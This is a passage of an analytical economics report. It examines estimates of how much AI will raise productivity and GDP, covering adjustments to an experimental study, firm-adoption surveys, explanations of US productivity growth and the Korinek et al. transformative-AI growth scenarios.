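With both corrections, the estimate falls from 20% to between 1.7% and 3.6%. Even if AI did every exposed task for free, the formula would give at most 11.3% with these values for exposure and the labour share.

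The formula is only approximate when savings are this large, because it ignores changes in what people buy. With full adoption, the gain would be about 8% if people kept consuming everything in the same proportions and about 12% if each type of work kept its share of spending, both well below 20%.

#### The 81% starting point

The 81.3% is also too high. Merali calculates it by dividing the gain in earnings per minute, $0.56, by $0.69. The $0.69 comes from a statistical model that adjusts for profession and task, and it appears to describe one reference group rather than everyone who worked without AI. Before adjustment, people working without AI earned an average of $0.98 per minute, and the gain was $0.49, or 50%.

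Average time fell by 101 seconds from 1,600, or about 6%, which is much less than even the 50% suggests, and this drop was not statistically significant. Average earnings per minute can rise far more than average time falls because a few very fast workers can raise average earnings a lot. Suppose two people each take 30 minutes to do a $15 task, earning $0.50 a minute. With AI, one takes 5 minutes and the other 50. Their total time falls by only 8%, but their average earnings per minute more than triple, to $1.65.

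Total time is the better measure for estimating labour costs across the economy. If the 6% saving grows in line with Merali's forecast of faster models, the cost saving after five years would be 38%. The gain would then be 4.3% with full adoption, 2.2% with half and 1.0% with Acemoglu's adoption rate. These figures leave out the improvement in quality, so they may be too low.

One of Merali's choices lowers the published estimate. Merali uses the 175.1% figure, which describes AI after five years, as an average for the decade, but the formula gives the gain at the end of the period. Using ten years of progress from the same 81.3% would raise the cost saving from 64% to 76% and the full-adoption result from 7.2% to 8.6%.

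#### What the study shows about better models

The study's main contribution is to compare models of different ability on the same tasks. It found that tasks took 8% less time for each year of model progress. This is the most important result for forecasts because the usual task-based calculations hold AI's abilities fixed. But the estimate includes people who worked without AI and treats them as if they had used a model from November 2022, so some of the 8% may be the benefit of having any AI at all. Among AI users only, a model trained with ten times as much computing power reduced time by about 6%, which could easily be due to chance.

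The evidence on quality is clearer. Merali had experts grade analytical and writing tasks on a scale up to 7. People working alone averaged 3.5. The AI models' scores without human help rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best model scored above 6. People working with AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they used, so they improved the weaker models' work but made the strongest models' work worse.

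An experiment that gives workers an assistant may therefore miss much of the benefit of a better model, at least on tasks like these. Firms could get more of this benefit if people edited the strongest models' work less, but they would then need another way to catch errors. Merali's participants also used a text chatbot with limited access to other software. They gained little on tasks that required several steps in outside programs, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Newer AI agents can do this kind of work themselves.

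## What surveys and productivity statistics show so far

Most estimators had to assume an adoption rate for the mid-2030s. Statistical agencies now survey firms about AI often enough to check whether adoption is on track to reach the assumed rates. So far, productivity statistics provide only a weak test of the growth estimates themselves.

### How many firms use AI

In June 2026, 35% of British businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology, according to the ONS, up from 12% in September 2023. In 2025, 20% of EU firms that size used AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier, according to Eurostat figures reported in Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). The US Census Bureau's rate for firms of all sizes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

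Bellon and colleagues report nearly equal adoption rates for mid-2025 (34% in the UK, 37% in the EU and 36% in the United States), whereas the figures above seem to put the UK well ahead. They use an ONS survey for the UK and a European Investment Bank survey for the EU and the United States. Their EU figure is almost twice Eurostat's for the same year. Their UK figure is also puzzling, because they say that UK adoption almost doubled between 2023 and 2025, and doubling the ONS's 12% gives only 24%.

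Surveys of workers produce yet another ranking. The ONS cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that found 43% of American workers and 36% of British workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026. International rankings of AI adoption are therefore a poor basis for policy unless they come from a single survey that used the same question in every country.

### Why surveys of one country disagree

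Survey estimates of AI adoption in the United States alone range from 18% to 78% for roughly the same months. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three of these surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, adds a version of the Bureau's figure that gives large employers more weight.

| Measure, November 2025 to January 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
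| Firms using AI in any business function (Census Bureau) | 18% |
| The same survey, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI at work | 41% |
| Firms using language models, according to executives, weighted by employment | 54% |
| Firms using any AI, according to executives, weighted by employment | 78% |

The measured rate of AI adoption depends on whether a survey counts every firm equally or weights firms by employment. Suppose 90 firms employ 5 people each, 10 firms employ 100 each, and only the large firms use AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 69% of workers work for a firm that uses it. In the US, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of workers, and they adopt AI more often than small firms do.

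Allen attributes the disagreement between the surveys mainly to differences in sampling and in the unit of analysis. The later Census working paper suggests that weighting explains less of it than this implies. Weighting raises the Bureau's rate from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap with the executives' survey. A gap also remains in Britain, where 71% of firms in the executives' survey used AI, compared with an ONS figure of 49% even among businesses with 250 or more employees.

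Measured AI use depends on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. It then changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 18%. In manufacturing the rate more than doubled, presumably because many manufacturers use AI in the office but not on the production line.

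The ONS reads out a list of technologies and counts a firm as an AI user if it uses any of them. A list can remind people of uses they would not have thought of as AI, which may be why the British rate is higher than the American one. Firm size does not seem to explain the gap, since American firms with 10 to 49 employees have about the same rate as American firms overall. The ONS survey leaves out finance and insurance, which have above-average adoption in the United States, so including them might make the British rate even higher.

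Survey results may depend on who answers. Executives may know about AI projects unknown to the person filling in a government form, and around a tenth of respondents to the Census survey said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to report that their firm uses AI.

Payment records avoid some of these problems. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. But the data appear to come from customers of Ramp, which issues business payment cards, and those firms may be younger and more interested in technology than average.

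### Any use and heavy use

Most firms that use AI do not use it much. In the ONS survey, only 10% of AI-using businesses with ten or more employees described their use as extensive, or about 3.5% of all businesses that size. The average number of AI technologies per AI-using business rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in almost three years. Of the American firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

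In November 2025, 41% of American workers had used generative AI for work, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that they used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

### Why a firm's answer is not an input to the formula

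The task-based formula needs the share of exposed tasks, measured by cost, that people do with AI. Getting there from a firm adoption rate takes two more numbers:

*share of exposed tasks done with AI ≈ share of workers whose employer uses AI × share of them who use it × share of their exposed work they use it for*

The survey of American workers gives a combined figure of 41% for the first two terms. There is no good national data on the third. If that 41% of workers used AI for a quarter of their exposed tasks, the input to the formula would be about 10%. AI users probably have more exposed work than other people, because adoption is highest in finance and professional services, and this would make the input somewhat higher.

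Putting a survey result directly into the formula makes the estimate depend heavily on the choice of survey. With Acemoglu's other inputs, the Census Bureau's 18% gives a TFP gain of 0.5%, while the executives' 78% gives 2.2%, although both figures describe the same economy in the same winter.

The adoption rates assumed for the mid-2030s are hard to check. The OECD economists define adoption as regular use in a firm's core business, which is closest to the Census Bureau's old question. On that measure, US adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, to just under 10%. At that pace, it would reach about 45% in 2034, in the middle of the 30% to 60% range that the OECD economists assume.

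BCG expects 76% of British firms to use AI by 2036. The ONS's broad measure has been rising by about 8 points a year and would reach 76% in 2031 if that continued. But BCG started from the narrower machine-learning measure, which had reached only 12% among firms with ten or more employees in June 2026. The number of firms using AI gives little reason to call the official adoption assumptions too high. It is less clear whether those firms will use AI for most of the work it could help with.

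### What firms and workers report

Yotzov and colleagues also asked executives how AI had affected their firms over the past three years. Of those surveyed, 89% reported no effect on labour productivity, defined as sales per employee, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or almost 0.5 percentage points a year. American executives expected 2.25%. These forecasts are well above the CBO's assumption and close to the lower half of the OECD's range for the UK. But executives expected output to rise by only 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%, so about half of the productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. That half would add to GDP only if those people found work elsewhere. Some of the extra sales may also come at competitors' expense.

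Businesses report few effects of AI on jobs so far. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) discusses a Census Bureau survey in which 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, 2.3% said AI had increased it and 2.0% said AI had reduced it. The ONS found that among British businesses using AI to improve their operations, 6% reported a smaller workforce because of AI and 1% a larger one.

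In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, which are more reliable than managers' impressions. Comparing workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, before and after chatbots arrived, they found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations.

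The Danish workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time. This is compatible with the 27% saving in Acemoglu's formula, which applies only to tasks done with AI. A worker who saves 27% of the time on tasks that take up a ninth of the working week saves 3% overall.

The study covers chatbots up to 2024, before AI agents came into wide use. It also measures pay and hours, not output, so it would miss a gain that employers kept entirely as profit or that workers used to produce better work in the same time. The result is therefore stronger evidence against rapid disruption of jobs than against a productivity gain.

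Later evidence is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds signs of an effect on early-career workers and in some narrow occupations, but only small effects on the labour market overall. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), cites early evidence that firms are hiring fewer young workers rather than dismissing existing ones. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* argues that claims of harm to particular groups are premature.

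### Data centres add to GDP before anyone uses them

AI's clearest effect on the US economy so far has come from spending to build it. US spending on computers and related equipment grew at an annualised rate of 104% in the first quarter of 2025, 62% in the second and 46% in the third, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). Investment in information technology more than offset declines in house building and in other business construction.

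Much less of this spending ends up in US GDP than the growth rates suggest, because GDP counts only domestic production. Suppose a company buys $100 million of servers, $80 million of which were made in Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $80 million, and GDP rises by $20 million. American firms design most AI chips, but factories in Asia make most of them. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related spending added meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, although the net amount varied a lot between quarters because imports did.

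None of this is a gain from *using* AI, and it is hard to measure. The national accounts have no separate entry for AI, so researchers have to infer it from broader categories that include ordinary office computers and software.

Once new AI data centres are running, they sell services, and Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that these sales could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has. Sales to households or customers abroad add to GDP directly, but sales to other domestic businesses may not. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $1 million and the law firm's falls by the same amount, unless the law firm produces more or saves on something else. AI sales can therefore boom even if the customers gain nothing.

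This distinction matters for one of the best pieces of evidence for optimism. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that labour productivity in the US information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the overall economy. But the sector includes companies that make and sell AI, and Carollo and colleagues note that AI developers already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. The faster growth could come from software companies working faster with AI, AI companies selling more of it, or both.

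### Is AI behind America's productivity growth?

US labour productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022. If AI caused the difference, it has already added more to annual productivity growth than most official forecasts show it adding in any year.

Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that productivity rose mostly because of labour hoarding. Many firms kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover quickly. As they later let the surplus shrink, they produced the same amount with fewer hours of work, which raises productivity without new technology. Luck supports this with three tests.

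1. **Growth accounting.** Growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year compared with 2013 to 2019, while output growth barely changed. Growth in capital also slowed, which is not what Luck would expect if firms were investing heavily in labour-saving technology. The slowdown in labour is large enough to account for the whole pickup in TFP growth.
2. **Utilisation.** The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of TFP that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, when labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.
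3. **Industries.** Luck took six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with the AI model Claude. None of them predicted which industries slowed their growth in hours after 2022, or where productivity accelerated. The amount of labour an industry had hoarded did predict the slowdown in hours, even after Luck accounted for exposure to AI.

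In the first test, hours would have slowed in the same way if AI had allowed firms to produce the same output with fewer people. The accounting therefore supports labour hoarding only if other evidence shows that the missing hours had been unproductive. The second test covers a single year of a volatile series and leaves out capital deepening, which accounts for most of AI's benefit in the IMF's model of the UK.

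The third test provides the independent evidence, but its data on productivity by industry end in 2024. In September 2024, fewer than 6% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. Luck therefore has good grounds for saying that AI did not start the acceleration, but much weaker grounds for saying it contributed nothing in 2025 and 2026.

Luck also compares the recent period with earlier ones. From 1995 to 2000, during the internet boom, output growth rose to about 5% a year from a norm of 3%. After the 2009 recession, productivity rose because firms cut hours faster than output fell. The recent pattern looks more like that period than the internet boom. It also differs from the years before the boom, when offices were adopting personal computers, because total hours were rising then.

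Labour hoarding can explain only a temporary rise in productivity, since firms eventually run out of surplus staff. If it explains an extra 1.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year for three years, firms had about 3% more labour than they needed in 2022. If growth stayed this high until 2028, the 2022 surplus would need to have been almost 7%, which is much harder to believe.

In the Federal Reserve paper, Carollo and colleagues similarly find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think AI will likely have large and lasting effects on productivity.

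How large the pickup looks also depends on when the comparison starts. Syverson (2026) says in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that the rise and fall in measured productivity during the pandemic was probably mostly an illusion, caused partly by changes in who was working. A comparison that starts in 2022 begins near the end of that distortion.

#### Evidence of some effect

Other studies do find a connection between AI and productivity. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, finds that productivity grew faster in industries with higher AI adoption. However, a few industries produced most of the national pickup in productivity growth, and AI adoption explains little of it. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, by Highfill and Samuels (2026) at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis,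 finds that AI raises productivity in its main model, but the result is less robust under different timing assumptions.

These findings need not contradict Luck's, because an effect could appear in the industries that use AI before it appears across all the industries that could use it. But higher productivity could also lead to AI use. Yotzov and colleagues find that more productive firms are more likely to use AI, and some of them would have grown faster than other firms even without it.

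Some economists outside government are more confident. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, quoted by Fortune (2026), notes that output in information and communications technology rose in late 2025 while employment fell, and concludes that AI "is making a large contribution to productivity growth". According to another Fortune article, the St. Louis Fed estimated in November 2025 that US productivity had grown by a cumulative 1.9% more than expected since the launch of ChatGPT. This would be about twice the labour productivity gain that Acemoglu's formula implies for a decade. But the 1.9% covers all growth above the earlier trend, including any effect of labour hoarding.

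Luck calculates that US borrowing over ten years could be about $2.2 trillion higher than forecast if the part of the acceleration caused by falling hours disappeared. He presents this as the cost of misjudging AI, but it corresponds to losing about 0.7 percentage points of annual growth, and the CBO attributes only 0.1 points to AI. By his own rule of thumb, losing that 0.1 points would add about $300 billion to borrowing.

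### Late gains or no gains?

Economists who expect large gains from AI argue, reasonably, that the gains have not yet appeared because firms may first have to reorganise around it, as they did around electricity. Soto and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on the "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity dips before it rises.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and 5 of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 95, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The redesign is a valuable investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. If the firm then produces 110 units with the same 100 workers, productivity appears to rise by 16% in one year, although the real improvement is 10%.

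AI may also produce gains that do not appear in the statistics. Statisticians often infer the output of service industries from revenue. If lawyers use AI to draft twice as many contracts and charge half as much for each, their revenue stays the same. Measured output rises only if the price index reflects the lower price.

People can use this argument to excuse any disappointing number, just as they could use PwC's explanation of its missing 14%. It is useful only if its supporters say what should happen next, and when. The table lists some observations that would help distinguish delayed gains from no gains.

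| Evidence | If the gains are late | If there are few gains |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity in industries highly exposed to AI | Pulls further ahead of other industries than it did before 2022 | Keeps to its earlier trend |
| US output and hours | Output accelerates while hours hold up | Productivity growth fades once firms have shed surplus staff |
| Firms that adopted AI early and use it heavily | Overtake similar firms after a few years | Perform like similar firms, even after reorganising |
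| Executives' reports | More of them report gains as use deepens | Use deepens, but about nine in ten still report none |

Soto and colleagues already track the first of these. American industries with high exposure to AI, including finance, professional services and information, have had faster productivity growth than others, but they also did before generative AI, and the gap has not clearly widened. The next year of industry data will be more informative than the years available to Luck, because adoption rose a lot in 2025.

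The third comparison is the most informative, but the data for it barely exist. It requires knowing how intensively each firm uses AI, for which tasks, and how its output changed afterwards. Goldschlag (2026) argues in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that researchers still lack detailed answers even to basic questions, such as what firms use AI for and how many of their workers use it. The ONS first asked about the extent of AI use in June 2026 and has built a dataset linking employers to their employees, which could eventually support such a comparison in Britain.

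The main US survey has become harder to follow over time because its wording has changed twice in a year. The first change raised the measured adoption rate by about 8 percentage points. The second came on 19 October 2026, when the Census Bureau, following an executive order on terminology, began asking businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The new question includes a note that this was formerly called AI.

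## Scenarios in which AI becomes far more capable

Many official estimates are based on AI abilities close to those of 2023 or 2024. The CBO counts applications already in production, and BCG counts only what AI can do now. The OECD economists assume that AI will help with more tasks over time but that the gain per task will stay at 30%. If AI keeps improving, all three estimates leave out part of the gain.

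AI has improved a great deal since then. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in AI's abilities is "already happening", and cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Even Acemoglu, whose growth estimate is among the lowest, accepts that AI has improved. In an October 2026 post, reprinted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he sees "no doubt that current AI models have impressive capabilities".

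### Three possible US economies in 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if AI's abilities and its use both grew until 2030. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the paper in September.

In the model, AI affects only management, professional, sales and office work, which together employ 62% of American workers. AI either helps a worker with a task or does the task alone. When it works alone, the task moves from labour to capital, as in the IMF's model of the UK, but here the displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. The TFP gain comes from a version of the task-based formula:

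*TFP gain ≈ labour share × affected tasks × diffusion × fall in cost*

Affected tasks correspond to exposure, and diffusion to adoption. Korinek and colleagues give the fall in cost in logarithms (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80), which the table converts into ordinary cost savings. All results are for the start of 2030.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected tasks | 20% | 30% | 50% |
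| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **TFP gain** | **0.7%** | **3.1%** | **13.4%** |
| Output gain | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Output growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario's inputs and TFP gain are almost the same as Acemoglu's. The main difference is that the gain arrives by 2030 instead of taking ten years. The CBO's projection of 1% more output by 2036 is lower than even this scenario's output gain. The substantial scenario's output gain is about the same as the IMF's 2026 estimate for the UK, in which the gain also takes ten years.

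#### What makes the extreme scenario extreme

The TFP gain in the extreme scenario is twice as large as Aghion and Bunel's because AI saves far more on each task. AI does 30% of the economy's work in the scenario (50% × 60%), the same share that Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply (60% × 50%).

AI's share of the economy's work would also have to grow more than twentyfold in three and a half years, from the roughly 1.4% that Korinek and colleagues estimate for mid-2026. Nearly half of the output gain arrives in the final year, which is why growth reaches 15%. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* says the scenario would probably require AI systems that improve themselves. The economists chose the path of AI's abilities in advance, so the model does not show how that self-improvement would happen.

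Growth of 15% a year would double the economy about every four and a half years, but nothing in the model implies that this growth would last. It comes from a rapid shift of existing work to AI, which would slow once most suitable work had shifted.

The scenario also requires enormous investment. By 2030, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. At the model's ratio of capital to output, the extra equipment and buildings would be worth about $66 trillion, or nearly two years of US output. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more new capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They argue that AI relies mostly on computing equipment, which companies can finance worldwide and build in a year or two. When they assume that investment responds less strongly to higher returns, the output gain falls from 32% to 21%.

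#### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits if governments and investors expect AI to transform the economy. Three months before the paper was published, Anthropic wrote in *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) that AI could bring growth "on a scale the modern world hasn't seen". According to Moll and Imas, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year. Growth in the extreme scenario is at the top of that range.

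Korinek and colleagues publish their inputs and attach no probabilities to the scenarios. In their extreme scenario, unemployment among office and professional workers is 18%, a result that does not make AI look appealing. Acemoglu and Moll both commented on a draft, although Anthropic did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions. Anthropic reports that some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

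The company's influence is most likely to matter in the choice of scenarios. A reader who sees three scenarios side by side may assume they are equally likely and take the middle one as the forecast. Anthropic's survey of nearly 11,000 American adults reinforces that impression, because the median respondent's expectations imply an output gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. The survey measures public expectations of AI rather than its likely effects.

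### The argument for growth above 10% a year

Some economists and AI researchers expect much faster growth than any official body does. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, asked whether world output could grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. Growth accelerated over the last 10,000 years because more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback ended when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because an economy can use extra output to build more AI workers.

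Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) develop this argument and weigh it against nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They conclude that none decisively rules out growth about ten times as fast as today's. Their case depends on two self-reinforcing processes.

**Investment.** In today's economy, doubling the number of machines does not double output, because there are not enough workers to use them. If machines could do all the work, that limit would disappear, and the capital stock would grow at this rate:

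*growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − share of capital that wears out*

If firms invest 30% of output, each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out each year, then capital and output grow by 10% a year without any new inventions. This growth rate depends heavily on how productive capital is. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, a unit of capital starts out producing only about 0.29 units of output a year, so the same investment rate would give growth of less than 4%.

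If AI also does research, each unit of capital can become more productive. In the example, if that productivity rose by 3% a year, the growth rate of the capital stock would rise from 10% to 15% within a decade, and output would grow even faster.

The usual objection is that new ideas are getting harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls the sharp fall in research productivity a basic fact about growth. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that growth can still accelerate if the fall is slow enough. Suppose doubling all the machines and AI workers raises output by only 60%, because land and some other resources stay fixed. An estimate of research productivity by Bloom and colleagues implies that doubling research eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Together, the two effects double output (1.6 × 1.25 = 2), which is enough to double the machines,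 AI workers and research again. If either effect is any larger, growth speeds up.

The fall in research productivity alone does not refute this reply, which already allows for it. But the reply requires AI to expand every part of research, including laboratory work and experiments. Korinek and colleagues assume that physical tasks will hold research back, and in their extreme scenario AI raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. They call this figure a likely lower bound because their model leaves out some ways new ideas could speed up automation.

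Simulated growth is sensitive to the share of tasks that AI automates. In a model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth above 30% a year requires AI to automate about 50% to 70% of tasks. Growth accelerates sharply well before that point, and with the default settings it does so within five years. The researchers call that result far too aggressive to be plausible.

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu points out that double-digit growth has happened many times in countries catching up with richer ones. This gives limited support for expecting such growth in the United States, because those countries could copy existing factories and methods, while the United States would have to invent most of what it adopted. AI might make inventing much faster, though.

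### Why better AI might not bring explosive growth

Moll and Imas call themselves "extremely bullish on AI", and they agree that standard growth theory allows explosive growth. They doubt that it will happen within 10 to 15 years, because it needs five conditions to hold at once:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that AI automates.
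- Firms invest enough to produce the extra output, and somebody buys it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- Automated research makes technology improve explosively.

#### Bottlenecks and falling prices

Work that AI cannot do limits how much AI can raise TFP. Under the formulas in Korinek and colleagues' paper, TFP would rise by about 49% if AI did the extreme scenario's 30% of work for free, and further improvement at those tasks could not raise it more. If AI did all management, professional, sales and office work for free, TFP would be about 2.6 times as high. Growth therefore depends more on how quickly AI spreads to new kinds of work than on how much better it gets at work it already does.

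Falling prices add to the problem through an effect called Baumol's growth disease. As AI made some things cheaper, people would spend more of their income on things that remain expensive, so further improvements in the cheaper things would add less to GDP. Moll and Imas's examples of what could stay expensive include messy jobs, services that buyers want a person to provide, and goods that need scarce physical inputs.

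#### Slow investment

Firms will build capacity only if they expect customers, and workers who lose their jobs have less to spend. Building also takes time. IMF (2026) describes electricity generation and grid capacity as critical constraints and warns that energy shortages could delay AI's spread. The time needed to build is an especially strong objection to the extreme scenario before 2030, given its $66 trillion of extra capital. The objection is weaker over 15 years because firms would have time to build power stations and could use AI to design and plan them.

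#### A baseline of 4% to 5%

Moll and Imas suggest that growth of 4% to 5% a year is a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they do not present it as a forecast. They recommend first considering how large the economy would become. Doubling it in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, while making it ten times as large requires 16.6%.

Two economists known for arguing against explosive growth still have a baseline far above the official figures, which supports the charge that those figures are too low. If growth would otherwise be about 2% a year, their baseline implies that AI adds two to three percentage points a year, which would make the economy 21% to 34% larger after ten years than without AI. The UK's 1.5 points would make it 16% larger, and the CBO expects AI to make it 1% larger.

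Moll has also bet money on the question. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), one side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. That side, which includes the philosopher William MacAskill, staked $60,000 against $240,000. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance above 20%, so people on that side need not think explosive growth is likely.

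#### Acemoglu on slow adoption

Acemoglu doubts the first of Moll and Imas's conditions. Digital Today reports that his view had changed little by May 2026, two years after he published his growth estimate, and that he named AI agents as one of the developments to watch. In a July essay, available in Chinese as Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he predicts that AI will be able to fully take over less than 5% of work within ten years. In the extreme scenario, AI does 27% of work without a person by 2030, compared with 9% in the substantial scenario and 2% in the modest one.

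Acemoglu gives the example of speech recognition. The program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was already 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers gained little from it for two decades because of company takeovers, poor marketing and compatibility problems. He also told Fortune (2026) that there was little evidence of wide AI adoption beyond coding, and that employment in customer service had barely changed.

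The example shows that an impressive technology can spread slowly, but speech software could do only one job, while AI agents can do many and some can help install themselves in a firm's systems. Acemoglu's evidence on employment is also indirect, since firms can use AI heavily without cutting staff. His point about adoption still matters, because the effects of abilities and adoption multiply. The table applies the formula from Korinek and colleagues to all four combinations of their modest and extreme inputs.

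| TFP gain by 2030 | Diffusion of 20% | Diffusion of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Modest abilities | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Extreme abilities | 4.8% | 14.4% |

Even if adoption were slow, AI with extreme abilities would produce almost seven times the modest gain. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to reject the extreme scenario, but it doesn't justify continuing to assume that AI will be only as capable as it was in 2023.

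### What a government should publish

*If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) collects forecasts ranging from Acemoglu's 0.1 extra percentage points of growth a year to Epoch AI's suggestion that growth could exceed 20%. A finance ministry still needs a single figure for its budget because it has to plan one level of borrowing, but publishing only that figure would hide how uncertain it is.

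Giving a range is more honest, but one wide enough to include every serious forecast would give a minister almost no guidance. It would also leave out how the results relate to each other. In the extreme scenario, owners of capital receive the entire gain, and workers' total income is about what it would have been without AI. Yet somebody who read only that output might rise by "2% to 32%" would probably expect the top of the range to solve the government's financial problems.

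Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), says that such fast growth would give governments options that are "unimaginable today". But the United States taxes income from capital more lightly than wages. If the tax rate on the extra capital income were 40% below the average rate on all income, output growth of 32% would raise federal revenue by about 19%, or less than 3% of GDP. Korinek and colleagues estimate that protecting the incomes of the workers most affected would require transfers of about 9% of GDP. The government could pay for these only by raising taxes, borrowing or cutting other spending.

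Named scenarios reveal problems like this because they show output, wages, unemployment and tax revenue together. They also give officials something to prepare for. "In some real sense, we have agency over which future is likely to materialize," the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

The main danger is that a minister will quote only the best scenario, as British ministers did with the IMF's upper one. Giving each scenario a rough probability would make that harder, and would stop readers from treating a 5% possibility and a 60% possibility as equally likely. Assigning these probabilities would require judgement, as choosing a central forecast already does.

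Public bodies have only partly done this. The OECD's scenarios include better AI, but not a large rise in the gain per task. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas went further in a chart described in Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*. It shows three paths for US GDP per person to 2050. One rises almost vertically, one falls to zero because humans go extinct, and one assumes productivity grows 0.3 percentage points faster. But a finance ministry can't plan with a line for GDP alone. It would get more use from a case like the substantial scenario, in which growth more than doubles and tax and welfare systems still work much as they do now.

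The best option is for the government to publish a central figure for the budget with two or three scenarios, their inputs and rough probabilities, and to say which statistics would make it change those probabilities. Korinek and colleagues' growth curves imply that by the start of 2028, AI would do about 2% of the economy's work in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the extreme one. Output would look similar in all three, because almost all of the divergence in output comes after 2027. A government could therefore use a survey of how much work people do with AI to see which scenario was unfolding before it could tell from GDP figures.

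## Which figures can be reproduced, and how they compare

Outsiders can find mistakes in an estimate only if its inputs are public. Merali published every number in the formula behind the estimate of a 20% gain, so anyone can make the two corrections that reduce it to between 1.7% and 3.6%. Outsiders can't check the UK government's estimate of £47 billion in the same way.

### Tracing a figure and recalculating it

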